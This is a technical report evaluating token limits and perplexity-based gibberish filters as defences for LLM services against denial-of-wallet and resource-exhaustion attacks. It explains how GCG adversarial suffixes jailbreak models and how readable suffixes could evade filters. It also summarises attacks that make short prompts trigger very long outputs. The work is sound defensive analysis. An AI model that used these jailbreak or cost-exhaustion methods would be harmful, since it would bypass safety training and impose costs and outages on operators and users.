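# Token limits and gibberish filters as low-cost defences for LLM services

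## What these filters are meant to protect against

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run such models and charge for access by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Many other businesses build products on that access. A shop's help assistant or a tool that summarises contracts is often a fairly thin layer of ordinary software around a model that another company runs.

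Anyone who can send text to an LLM service can run up its operator's costs or try to get the model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. Operators often put a check in front of the model for each problem. A length limit guards against runaway costs, and a gibberish filter, which rejects nonsense text, guards against machine-generated strings that get the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Both checks are cheap because neither has to run the large model.

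### One request and its bill

Software first splits each request into tokens, the units in which the model reads and writes and in which the provider charges. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The number of characters per token varies with the language and can differ between models, so a character limit only roughly approximates a token limit.

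The model then processes the whole input in one pass and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. Input of ordinary length therefore takes one large run, while output takes one run per token, which is probably the main reason output costs more. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives GPT-6.2 Astra's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. Output costs five times as much as input in both cases.

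Many current models also generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer. The user never sees these tokens, but OpenAI bills them as output, so even a one-line reply can be expensive. Counting the input tokens beforehand does not help predict this cost.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, that model, an earlier one in the same family, can generate up to 128,000 tokens per request, at $50 per million. If an operator rejects every input above 4,000 tokens, the input costs at most 4 cents per request, at $10 per million, but the output can still cost $6.40. The limit still saves money, because without it a single prompt of 300,000 tokens would cost $6 in input alone (OpenAI doubles the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens). But it caps only the input cost, and output tokens have a higher price.

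A filter can sit at three points along this path. One is the application, the operator's own software, where the user's text is still separate from the standing instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool descriptions that the software will add. A check here can apply to the user's words alone. The application can also measure the complete request before sending it. OpenAI's *Counting tokens* describes an interface that takes the same payload as a real request and returns its token count, including the tokens used by tool descriptions.

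A company may also put a gateway between its applications and the LLM providers to cap, route and meter all the traffic between them. Microsoft argues in a post on the cost of AI agents that a gateway's weakness is that it handles one request at a time, identified by an API key (the secret string that ties a request to a paying account), while an agent may make many requests during one job.

The provider also sets its own limits. GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, which bounds what the model can work with in one request, an output maximum of 128,000 tokens, and a ceiling on requests and tokens per minute. OpenAI says the per-minute ceilings keep access fair and reliable. They have little to do with what a customer can afford. A customer in the highest tier can send up to 40 million tokens a minute, which costs $400 a minute at the ordinary input price. A spending cap, which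 stops the service once a user, key or session reaches a maximum amount of money or tokens, is a separate control from size and rate limits.

### Denial of wallet

Security researchers described the financial threat before there was much of an LLM industry. In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) studied serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small functions and a cloud platform runs them on demand, starts as many copies as the traffic requires, and charges for running time. A classic denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests until it stops responding. The same flood may not take down a serverless application, because the platform scales up to handle it, but the owner is billed for the extra usage. Kelly and colleagues defined denial of wallet as the intentional, massive and continual triggering of such functions so that inflated usage bills exhaust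 the victim's finances.

The phrase was not theirs. It had appeared in an earlier report on serverless risks by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software vulnerabilities, and other writers had spoken of "denial of capital". Nor did Kelly and colleagues have any attacks to examine: they knew of none on public record, and worked out the likely patterns from what attackers already did in denial of service. (Operators of LLM services have since received some very real bills, largely by way of stolen keys.)

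Several of those conjectures fit LLM services well. One concerned inputs that are small but slow to process. Some text-matching routines take exponentially longer as a hostile input grows, and a platform that bills per tenth of a second charges for all of that time until a timeout, commonly five minutes, stops the function. The LLM equivalent is a short prompt that triggers a very long answer. Another conjecture was the "leech", a program that calls the service indefinitely at a rate low enough to pass for normal traffic. Unlike an attacker trying to take a service down, who has to overwhelm it all at once, one trying to run up a bill can spread the requests over months. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) also points out that performance often does not suffer, which leaves conventional monitoring with little to detect.

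Kelly and colleagues were also sceptical that limits solve the problem. They wrote that timeouts and throttling turn an attack on finances into an attack on resources, because honest users are locked out once traffic reaches the limit. Any spending cap on an LLM service has the same drawback, though it is usually worth accepting, since an outage ends and a large debt may not. Limits that adjust to demand have a further problem, because an attacker who increases traffic gradually enough can cause the system to treat it as normal. OpenAI's per-minute limits rise automatically as a customer sends more requests and spends more, so they are a poor defence against a patient attacker.

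OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers these threats to LLM applications. It describes an application that lets users run the model excessively and without control. As a result, the service may slow down or fail, the operator may face ruinous costs, or a competitor may collect enough outputs to copy the model. The entry includes denial of wallet, in which attackers exploit pay-per-use pricing through a high volume of operations.

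OWASP recommends strict input validation to keep inputs within reasonable size limits, but gives no figure and no method for choosing one. This would help with its example of an uncontrolled input, in which one unusually large text consumes memory and processor time and slows or crashes the service. Its example of denial of wallet depends on the number of operations, which a cap on the size of each input does not limit. Other measures on OWASP's list come closer to addressing that problem, such as per-user quotas, timeouts and continuous monitoring of usage.

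Unbounded consumption ranked tenth and last in OWASP's 2025 list and sixth in the August 2026 edition. OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs involved in dealing with it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, describes a shift in emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no expense. Reasoning models and chains of tools multiply the effect. OWASP still recommends quotas on the number of requests, but according to Invicti these are no longer enough, and OWASP now also recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps, and automatic cut-offs for agents.

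The climb from tenth to sixth doesn't mean much on its own, because a vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the ranking. The remaining quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The rank therefore mainly reflects what people in the field worry about. The incident data may well understate this risk, since a company that pays an inflated invoice has no particular reason to report a vulnerability.

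*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks designed to waste computation and finds that they work mainly by making the model generate too much. In some cases the model stays on task but elaborates far beyond what is useful, and in others it stops converging and falls into loops. Most of this work on text models assumes that the attacker has access to the model's internals, so it is weaker evidence about commercial services, where outsiders have no such access. The finding is consistent with the price lists, however, since output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. An attacker trying to raise the provider's costs therefore has more reason to target output, and a limit on input length would not stop that.

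### Adversarial suffixes

The gibberish filter has a different origin. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, and users look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past this training. Until 2023, people devised most of the jailbreaks that worked, typically by inventing a scenario to mislead the model. These jailbreaks took a lot of work to write and tended to fail. They were also written in ordinary sentences, so a gibberish filter would not detect them.

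*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated way to get a model to comply with a forbidden request. The method leaves the request unchanged and appends a string, called the adversarial suffix. A computer search improves this string step by step to raise the probability that the model will begin its reply by agreeing. Targeting the opening is enough because a model that has started to comply usually continues. The search, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), changes the string one position ("coordinate") at a time, uses the model's gradients to guess which replacement tokens are worth trying, and greedily keeps the best candidate it finds at each step.

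Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so Zou and colleagues ran the search on small open models. They got one of these, Vicuna, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Surprisingly, the suffixes also worked on commercial models not used in the search, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. These figures are from 2023, and all of the models are long out of date.

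Attack success rates from this family of experiments are best taken as approximate, because the scoring is rough. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a rule from Zou and colleagues that counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Under this rule, a rambling and useless reply counts as a success, and a reply that apologises and then complies counts as a failure.

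The suffixes probably look like gibberish because the search scores them only on the probability of a compliant opening. A replacement that raises that probability slightly more than the alternatives is chosen even if it wrecks the grammar. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and only a tiny share of them would pass for English, so a search that ignores readability has almost no chance of finding one. The result is typically a run of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code.

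The gibberish is therefore a by-product of how the attacker set up the search. If this explanation is right, the attack doesn't depend on it, and an attacker can try to remove it by adding readability to the score. The same kind of search has also been used in attacks that raise a service's costs. Zhang and colleagues list work that used GCG to keep a model from ending its answer. A gibberish filter could in principle catch some of these attacks as well.

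### Perplexity and the error rates

Some gibberish filters are classifiers, small models trained on examples of clean and nonsensical text. Others rely on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. The filter runs the text through a model, often a small one, and notes the probability that the model gave to each token in view of the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

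perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N) = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If each of the four tokens has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is 10,000. Fluent prose tends to have low perplexity and random fragments high perplexity, so an operator can set a threshold and reject any text above it. This report discusses where to set the threshold later, with the experiments.

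A text's perplexity depends on the model that measures it, and harmless text can score high, for instance if it is in a language that is rare in the model's training data or consists of part numbers. Perplexity is also an average, so a long text can dilute a short stretch of nonsense. Suppose that 180 tokens of ordinary prose have a perplexity of 10, and somebody appends 20 tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The whole text then has a perplexity of about 20, although the suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000.

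A filter's detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A stricter threshold generally raises both, so neither figure means much without the other. Whether a filter is worth having also depends on how common attacks are, and in most traffic they are rare. For example, if a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, a filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% will block 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks will be attacks.

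A detection rate also holds only for the attacks in the test. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs with knowledge of the defence it faces. To get around a length limit, the attacker may only need to send many short requests instead of a long one. To get around a perplexity threshold, the attacker has to find a suffix that both makes the model comply and reads like plausible text. That search is harder, but only experiments can show how much harder. Zou and colleagues pointed to a discouraging precedent in image recognition, where hardly anyone uses the best defences against manipulated inputs because they are slow, make the system worse on normal images, and usually work only against a narrowly defined kind of attack. Token limits and gibberish filters are fast, but whether they make the service worse for normal requests or stop only a narrow kind of attack has to be checked case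 by case.

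## LLM Guard's token-limit scanner

LLM Guard is an open-source Python toolkit, developed by the security company Protect AI, that checks the text entering and leaving a language model. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* counts 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for replies, and an operator switches on only the ones a service needs. One of the prompt scanners, TokenLimit, flags prompts that are too long. It is the only scanner that Protect AI's *Attacks* names as a defence against attacks on availability, such as denial of service.

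Protect AI no longer maintains the toolkit. Its code repository became read-only on July 9, 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived* by Ben, who writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product. The package still installs, and *llm guardrails maintained* is a separately run copy whose developers promise security fixes. The end of maintenance matters less for TokenLimit than for scanners built on trained models, because counting tokens doesn't require keeping up with new attacks.

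### How the scanner works

An operator sets a token limit and an encoding, which is the vocabulary and rules a tokeniser uses to split text. The example in Protect AI's *Token Limit Scanner* uses a limit of 4,096 tokens and cl100k_base, the encoding of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The limit probably comes from the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could handle 4,096 tokens in total. For each prompt, the scanner counts the tokens with tiktoken, OpenAI's open-source tokeniser, and compares the count with the limit. It then returns a version of the text, a flag marking the prompt as valid or invalid, and a risk score to the application.

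LlamaIndex, whose software connects language models to collections of documents, published a tutorial that tests the scanner on a harmless 961-token text, with the limit set at 400 tokens. In the log, from December 2024, the scanner split the text into three chunks and returned the first chunk, a flag marking the text as invalid, and a risk score of 1.0, the highest possible. According to Protect AI's *Changelog*, the final release, from May 2025, computes risk differently, so its score may differ.

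The scanner therefore blocks nothing, and the application has to act on the flag. If the application ignores the flag and forwards the returned text, the model receives only the first chunk, which in the logged run stops mid-sentence. This caps the cost about as well as a refusal does. But people often paste in a document and type their question underneath, so the model would get part of the document and no question. Refusing the prompt is usually better if the user is told why. The application in the tutorial replied only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Drupal's *Input Length Limit Guardrail*, a similar check for websites, has a more useful default message, which gives the length of the input and the maximum.

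The tutorial also defeats the purpose of the limit, because its function for checking length sends the whole prompt to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and waits for the answer before running the scanner. The log of the blocked request contains Gemini's complete summary of the 961 tokens. The function that checks for toxic language does the same, so the operator paid for two answers to a prompt that the application refused. The tutorial checks replies in the same way, so an accepted question leads to four model calls when one would be enough. The problem is in the tutorial's code rather than the scanner, and a length check saves money only if it runs before the first call to a paid model.

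The check takes very little time for ordinary prompts. Protect AI reports an average of 0.31 milliseconds for an input of length 282 on one Amazon server, and 0.41 on a Microsoft one. The benchmark has only five runs per machine, and Protect AI doesn't state whether 282 is a number of characters or of tokens. The percentiles for the Amazon server suggest that one run took about a millisecond and the other four less than 0.2, so the average mostly reflects one slow run. The same table lists 914,308 queries per second, which is impossible at 0.31 milliseconds each on one ordinary server. That number is 282 divided by the average time, so it measures characters or tokens per second. Even so, a model usually takes seconds to answer, and nobody would notice a delay of a millisecond.

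### What the limit saves

At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, a prompt of 200,000 tokens costs $0.80 and one of 4,096 tokens costs about $0.016. The limit cuts the maximum input cost of a single prompt by a factor of 49 but does not change the cost of the reply.

An attacker can cause the same $0.80 of input costs by sending 49 prompts of 4,096 tokens, which takes a few lines of code. At one such prompt per second, the input bill comes to about $1,416 a day, and every prompt passes the check. A per-request limit is good protection against accidents, such as a user pasting in an entire book or a faulty program attaching the wrong file. But it only raises the number of requests a deliberate attacker needs, so the operator also has to limit how many requests each user can make. OWASP lists request quotas separately from size limits.

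Protect AI also added rate limiting to LLM Guard's API server, which runs the scanners as a separate service, in February 2024. A developer who imports the TokenLimit scanner directly into an application, as in Protect AI's example, has to build rate limiting separately.

With both limits in place, the highest daily input cost that one user can cause is simple to work out:

maximum daily input cost = requests per day × (token limit + tokens the application adds) × price per token.

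Suppose a service allows 200 requests a day and 4,096 tokens per request, and the application adds 6,000 tokens of instructions and documents each time. At $4 per million tokens, one user can cause at most $8.08 a day in input costs. With the same additions, a service for reviewing contracts could allow 50,000 tokens per request and 36 requests a day, for a daily maximum of $8.06 per user. An operator whose users need long inputs can therefore afford a high token limit if those users don't need many requests.

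Other products limit the total number of tokens directly, so the operator doesn't have to balance the two. The example configuration in Fairvisor's *LLM Token Limiter* limits each prompt to 4,096 tokens and total use to 120,000 tokens a minute and 2 million a day. With only the per-minute limit, a client could use 172.8 million tokens in a day, which would cost $691 at the input price above. The daily limit reduces that to 2 million tokens, or $8.

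Token limits can also use the provider's own counts. MuleSoft's *LLM Token Based Rate Limit Policy* adds up the tokens that the provider reports for requests, replies and hidden reasoning. Once the total exceeds the limit, it refuses further calls until the current period ends. The provider presumably bills by these counts, so they should be more reliable than an estimate. But they are available only after the model has processed the request, so the policy can't stop one enormous prompt from a user who is still under the limit. A check like TokenLimit can, so it makes sense to run both.

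All of these limits depend on recognising who sent a request. An attacker with a hundred accounts has a hundred allowances, and a service that needs no login may have only the network address to go by. Many honest users, such as those in an office or university, can share one address and would then share one allowance. Requiring an account with a verified payment method makes extra allowances harder to get but drives away people who only wanted to try the service. An operator who doesn't want to require such an account can give anonymous visitors a small allowance and cap total spending on them.

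### Different tokenisers and languages

The scanner's count is exact only if the scanner and the served model use the same encoding. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) explains that different models use different encodings, and LangChain's *Split by token* recommends counting with the tokeniser of the model in use. An operator who copies Protect AI's example but serves a newer model, or one from another company, gets only an approximate count. Prediction Guard's *AI rate limiting*, a vendor's blog post, claims that Claude models typically split English prose into more tokens than GPT-4o does, and that the ratio varies by type of content.

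An error of this size hardly matters for controlling costs. If the served model needs 30% more tokens than the scanner counts, a prompt at the limit costs $0.021 instead of $0.016, which is still a small fraction of $0.80. The error matters more when the limit is meant to keep a text within a model's context window, because a small undercount can make the request fail. Setting the limit 20% or 30% below the window prevents most of these failures. OpenAI's counting interface is more accurate for its own models but requires an extra network call. Gateway counts can also be inaccurate. Cloudflare's *Token counting* describes its count as a general approximation, and when Cloudflare can't find the prompt inside a request, it counts the whole request body, which overstates the prompt's length.

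Differences between languages are a bigger problem, since they affect honest users every day. Developers often build a tokeniser's vocabulary from mostly English text. Common English words get their own tokens, while words in a language that is rare in that text break into several pieces, sometimes down to single bytes. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses three bytes for a Hindi or Thai character, so in the worst case one character becomes three tokens, compared with about four characters per token in English. Most text is far from this worst case, but some languages need several times as many tokens as English for the same content.

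A limit of 4,096 tokens allows about 3,000 words of English. Someone writing in a language that needs three times as many tokens can submit only the equivalent of about 1,000 English words. The limit still tracks the operator's costs, because the provider charges three times as much for the same content in that language. An operator who cares more about treating users equally can set a higher limit for those languages and accept the higher cost per request, which at these prices is a few cents. Counting with an old encoding makes no sense for a model that has a newer one. OpenAI's o200k_base has about twice the vocabulary of cl100k_base and generally splits non-English text into fewer tokens, so a scanner that still uses cl100k_base rejects texts that the model could process for less than the scanner's count implies.

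### Long documents

Many people use LLM services because they have long documents to read. A limit of about 3,000 English words excludes most contracts, academic papers and meeting transcripts. It is less than half a percent of what GPT-6 Astra can accept. An attacker loses little when the scanner rejects a long prompt, but an honest user may have no other way to get a long contract summarised.

A user can split the document and submit the pieces one at a time, using standard software. For example, a function in Neo4j's *Count tokens and chunk text by token length* cuts a text at line breaks if it can, otherwise at spaces, and otherwise wherever the limit falls. But a document of 40,000 tokens costs the operator the same in ten pieces as in one, or more if every request repeats the same instructions. The model also never processes the whole document at once, so its answer may miss a contradiction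 between a clause on page 2 and one on page 30.

An operator should probably set different limits for different functions of a service, such as a few thousand tokens for a chat box and 50,000 or more for uploaded documents, with fewer uploads per day. The operator's own records are the best guide for choosing them. If 99.5% of past uploads had fewer than 60,000 tokens, a limit of 60,000 would turn away one upload in 200, and the formula above gives the cost of allowing uploads of that size.

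### Text added after the check

TokenLimit counts only the text that the application passes to it, and many applications pass only the user's latest message. In the LlamaIndex tutorial, the scanner checks the user's question, and the first test question has 15 tokens. The application then searches a company's investor presentation for up to nine relevant pages and sends them to the model as images along with the question. The scanner has therefore counted only a tiny part of the model's input.

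Earlier messages can have the same effect, because most chat applications send the conversation so far with every new message. Drupal's check has an option to count all messages together, but it is off by default. Neo4j recommends setting the limit slightly below the provider's maximum to leave room for templates and system instructions. That works if the additions are short and always about the same length, but nine retrieved pages are long and vary in length.

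Counting tokens last is more reliable. The *Token limiter processor* in Mastra, a framework for building AI applications, counts the prompt after the earlier steps have changed it and trims it if necessary. It always keeps the system messages, which contain the operator's instructions, and it keeps or removes a tool's result together with the call that produced it. A check at this point covers the whole prompt, but it doesn't show whether the user or the application made the prompt too long, and a user who typed 15 tokens shouldn't get an error message about length. It therefore makes sense to check the user's text first, with an error message the user can act on, and then trim the complete prompt without involving the user.

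### The cost of counting

The scanner has to tokenise a prompt to measure its length, and the log from the LlamaIndex tutorial shows that it tokenises the whole prompt rather than stopping at the limit. It also wrote the entire text to the log in a warning, so many huge prompts could fill an operator's disk. The processing time is tolerable for normal prose, since Protect AI's figures imply less than a second for 200,000 tokens if time grows in proportion to length.

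For some text it grows much faster. Tiktoken first cuts a text into pieces, roughly at word boundaries. Within each piece, it starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that ranks highest in its vocabulary. If it rescans the whole piece after every merge, the work increases with the square of the piece's length. This is harmless with ordinary words, because 4,000 five-letter words need only about 56,000 steps. A single "word" of 20,000 characters that ends up as 2,500 tokens needs 17,500 merges and almost 200 million steps. The programmer l0rinc (2024) reported that tokenising such a word can take several seconds, and proposed a faster algorithm.

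That word would pass TokenLimit, since its 2,500 tokens are well below the limit of 4,096. An attacker could therefore send a 20-kilobyte request that keeps a server's processor busy for several seconds, about ten thousand times the scanner's documented average time. Protect AI offers the scanner as a defence against denial of service, but it could itself become a target of such an attack.

Willison, in *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models*, passed on a warning from the developer Tom MacWright that a string of 100,000 characters might be enough to take down a service in this way. By then, the problem had been on tiktoken's public list of open issues for more than a year. Operators can easily check whether an installation still has it by testing it with a long string. The programmer dzhulgakov, in *Extremely slow (quadratic) tokenization speed for a sequence of dashes*, found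 the same behaviour in the tokeniser of Harmony, OpenAI's software for formatting prompts to its gpt-oss models. The Hugging Face tokeniser for the same model did not slow down, so the cause is how the software does the merging, not tokenisation itself.

Willison advised cutting the text by characters before giving it to tiktoken. A limit on bytes is even simpler, because a web server can enforce it while the request is still arriving. It also limits the number of tokens in every language, because a tokeniser that starts from single bytes never produces more tokens than there are bytes. A text of 64 kilobytes therefore can't exceed about 65,000 tokens with any such encoding. Replacing the token limit with a byte limit would also be unfair, however, since a Thai character takes three times as many bytes as an English letter. An operator can avoid this by setting a generous byte limit and applying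 the token limit to text that passes it. Sixty-four kilobytes is about four times the size of 4,096 tokens of English, which leaves room for most text in other scripts.

A byte limit alone doesn't solve the problem, because the word of 20,000 characters fits easily within 64 kilobytes. Torchtune, the PyTorch project's library for fine-tuning language models, feeds text to tiktoken in slices of limited size and also breaks up long stretches without spaces. Breaking up a long word can change the count by a few tokens, which is harmless if the count is only compared with a limit. Operators who can't change the tokeniser can set a time limit on the check and refuse any prompt that exceeds it.

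### What length reveals about attacks

TokenLimit does not defend against adversarial suffixes. Adding a suffix of about 20 tokens to a 50-token request makes a prompt of about 70 tokens, which any usable limit would allow. A low limit does constrain jailbreaks that depend on very long prompts, such as those that give the model a great many examples.

Length can still be useful in combination with other evidence. Cloudflare gives an example rule that applies to prompts of more than 3,000 tokens whose score also indicates prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override the application's instructions. Cloudflare says attackers commonly pad such attempts with long context. The rule doesn't affect most people who submit long documents, because length alone doesn't trigger it. It also misses every shorter injection, so the operator needs another rule for those that doesn't rely on length.

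## Short prompts that trigger very long answers

A limit on input length does not limit the length of the reply. The reply usually costs more to serve than the prompt because the model has to run again for every token it generates, including hidden reasoning. Until the reply is finished, the server also keeps intermediate results for all the text so far in its processors' memory, so one long reply leaves less room for other users' requests.

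An attacker can slow an LLM service with a few short prompts that each trigger a very long reply. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) contrast such attacks with classical denial of service, which depends on a high volume of traffic. In a latency attack, a single well-formed request of ordinary size causes the extra work, so it often passes filters on request rate and input size.

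The attacker may also pay nothing for the extra output. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReasoningBomb* that subscribers pay a largely fixed fee however much computation they use. The operator of a free help assistant is worse off, since it pays a provider for every token and collects no fee.

### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues generated short prompts automatically and sent them to ten models. Two did not reason explicitly, five were open reasoning models, and three were Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, whose makers have since released newer models. With prompts of up to 256 tokens, the models generated 18,759 tokens per prompt on average. Averages for individual models ranged from 2,688 for Kimi-K2, which does not reason explicitly, to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2, a reasoning model. In the eight reasoning models, about 85% of the output was reasoning.

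For comparison, the same models generated an average of 1,158 tokens for short factual questions, 4,267 for a set of trickier everyday questions and 11,926 for problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The best rival method reached 13,904. Replies to the attack prompts were only about 1.6 times as long as replies to the competition problems, which an honest student might well submit, so it is hard to recognise an attack by the length of the reply.

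The paper's abstract also gives a ratio of output length to prompt length of 286.7. This ratio comes from a different setting than the 18,759 tokens. The outputs are only 6 to 7 times as long as those for harmless queries.

| Maximum prompt length | Average prompt | Average output | Output divided by prompt | Growth over harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 60 | 17,096 | 287 | 6.3 |
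| 256 tokens | 181 | 18,759 | 104 | 6.9 |
| 512 tokens | 375 | 17,570 | 47 | 6.5 |

The output is nearly the same in all three settings, so the ratio of 287 mostly reflects how short the prompts are. A harmless 20-token question with a 1,158-token reply also has a high ratio, at 58. The growth figure depends on which harmless queries are used for comparison. The values in the table correspond to the average of the factual and everyday questions, but 18,759 tokens is a 16-fold increase over the factual questions alone and a 4.4-fold increase over the everyday ones. Operators estimating costs should probably ignore both ratios and look at the number of tokens.

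In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used even shorter prompts, of 20 tokens, on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens, so we can't tell from their main experiment how long the replies would have become. This limit also capped the ratio of output to prompt tokens at 205, whereas a limit of 32,768 tokens would have allowed 1,638. Their prompts produced longer replies than four comparison methods in nearly every test, although on Llama 3.2 an older method did better when the attacker could spend very little on the search. Finding a prompt that reached the limit cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents in the most expensive case they give. But prompts made for one model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, so an operator who changes models may force an attacker to start again.

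Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, placed 20 tokens of machine-optimised text in front of ordinary questions and compared the replies with those to the same questions alone, which is a cleaner measure of growth. They tested the attack on three open models and compared it with twelve other methods. The largest increase was 31.5-fold, from 424 to 13,346 tokens, for a small DeepSeek model on school-level arithmetic problems. It was this large partly because the model normally answers these problems briefly. On the same problems, the increase was 7.8-fold for gpt-oss-20b and 3.3-fold for QwQ-32b.

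Newer and larger models are also vulnerable. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a version of the attack that needs no access to the model's internals raised the average answer length on the arithmetic problems from 240 tokens to 2,860. On three harder sets of tasks, the increase was only 2.6-fold to 3.2-fold, but the answers were longer, at up to 15,316 tokens.

### Gibberish filters against resource abuse

Some of these attacks use nonsense text, which a gibberish filter may stop. Liu and colleagues combined a perplexity filter with a second check, in which GPT-4o assessed whether a prompt seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning. Together, the checks flagged every prompt from Engorgio, an earlier method that produces high-perplexity gibberish, but only 0.2% of the team's own attack prompts, which read like ordinary questions. Because the checks were combined, the results don't show how much the perplexity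 filter contributed. They also caught every prompt from AutoDoS, another earlier method, but those prompts averaged 5,215 tokens, so an input limit of 4,096 tokens would have caught most of them too.

Blocking Engorgio achieved little in this test, because its prompts produced an average of only 199 tokens from the model under attack, compared with 1,394 for the harmless factual questions. Engorgio needs access to a model's internals, which may be why it did badly against models that Liu and colleagues could only query. The filter's false positive rate of 0% is weak evidence that it would let harmless prompts through in general, because the harmless inputs were factual questions and competition problems in clean English, not the kinds of harmless text that tend to have high perplexity.

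Later attacks do not always use readable text. Miao and colleagues published after Liu and colleagues but still used nonsense. In their simulation of a service where 10% of requests were attacks, an average of 17.4 requests ran at once, compared with 2.2 without an attack. A perplexity filter on the input reduced the average to 11.0.

The filter probably missed many of the prompts because the ordinary question after the nonsense lowered each prompt's overall perplexity. With the perplexities from the earlier dilution example, a prompt with 20 tokens of nonsense and a 60-token question has a perplexity of about 56. A threshold low enough to catch that prompt would also reject a lot of legitimate text.

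The load figures are rough, though. In another run of the simulation, a detector of repeated phrases in the output flagged only ten replies and banned three accounts for ten minutes each, yet the load fell from 17.4 to 9.1. The attacker had 20 accounts and the test lasted 50 minutes, so the bans removed at most 3% of the attacker's total account time, which is too little to explain a fall of almost half. Part of the perplexity filter's apparent benefit may also be chance.

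Li and colleagues did not test a filter on prompts. Their search scored prompts only by the length of the reply, not by how readable the prompts were, so a gibberish filter might catch many of them.

Checking the output works no better against readable attacks. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of each reply, and it flagged 1.3% of replies to their attack prompts and 1.1% of replies to the competition problems, so it could not usefully distinguish attacks from legitimate requests. Miao and colleagues' judge for excessive reasoning missed up to 65.6% of attacks, and it ran only after the model had finished generating, when the operator had already incurred the cost.

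### The cost with and without an output limit

An output limit works regardless of how the prompt is worded. At Claude Opus 5.5's current price of $20 per million output tokens, a reply of 18,759 tokens costs about $0.38. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it costs about $0.02. The 181-token prompt costs less than a tenth of a cent in either case, and any usable input limit would accept it. (The 18,759 tokens are an average for ten older models, so Opus 5.5 might generate more or fewer.)

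Like the input limit, the output limit applies to each request separately. An attacker who sends one such prompt per second causes output costs of about $32,400 a day without a limit and $1,770 with one. If the operator limits the number of requests too, the earlier formula for input costs only needs a second term:

maximum daily cost per user = requests per day × (input tokens × input price + output limit × output price).

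In the earlier example of 200 requests a day, one user's input could cost at most $8.08 a day. Output adds at most $4.10 a day with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and at most $64 with a limit of 16,000. So the output limit is the most important number in the formula for any service that allows long replies.

Miao and colleagues conclude that spending caps do little against their attack, but they measured server load rather than money. Each account in their simulation had a $5 budget, enough for about 100,000 output tokens, so the attacker's 20 accounts could generate 2 million tokens in total. The attacker sent roughly 100 requests of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens each, or at most about 1.5 million tokens. If the attacker spread these requests evenly across the accounts, none reached its cap. The caps still kept the 20 accounts from costing the operator more than $100, which is the main purpose of a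 cap for an operator that buys access from a provider.

### Operators with their own servers

Operators that run a model on their own hardware have fixed capacity, so an attacker can still overload the server under a limit that keeps the bill small. Li and colleagues sent ten attack prompts a minute to a small model on four older graphics cards. With replies of up to 32,768 tokens, memory ran out after about 80 prompts and many requests failed. Limiting replies to 1,024 tokens did almost nothing to reduce the slowdown, and the service was still much slower with a limit of 256. It remained stable only with a limit of 128.

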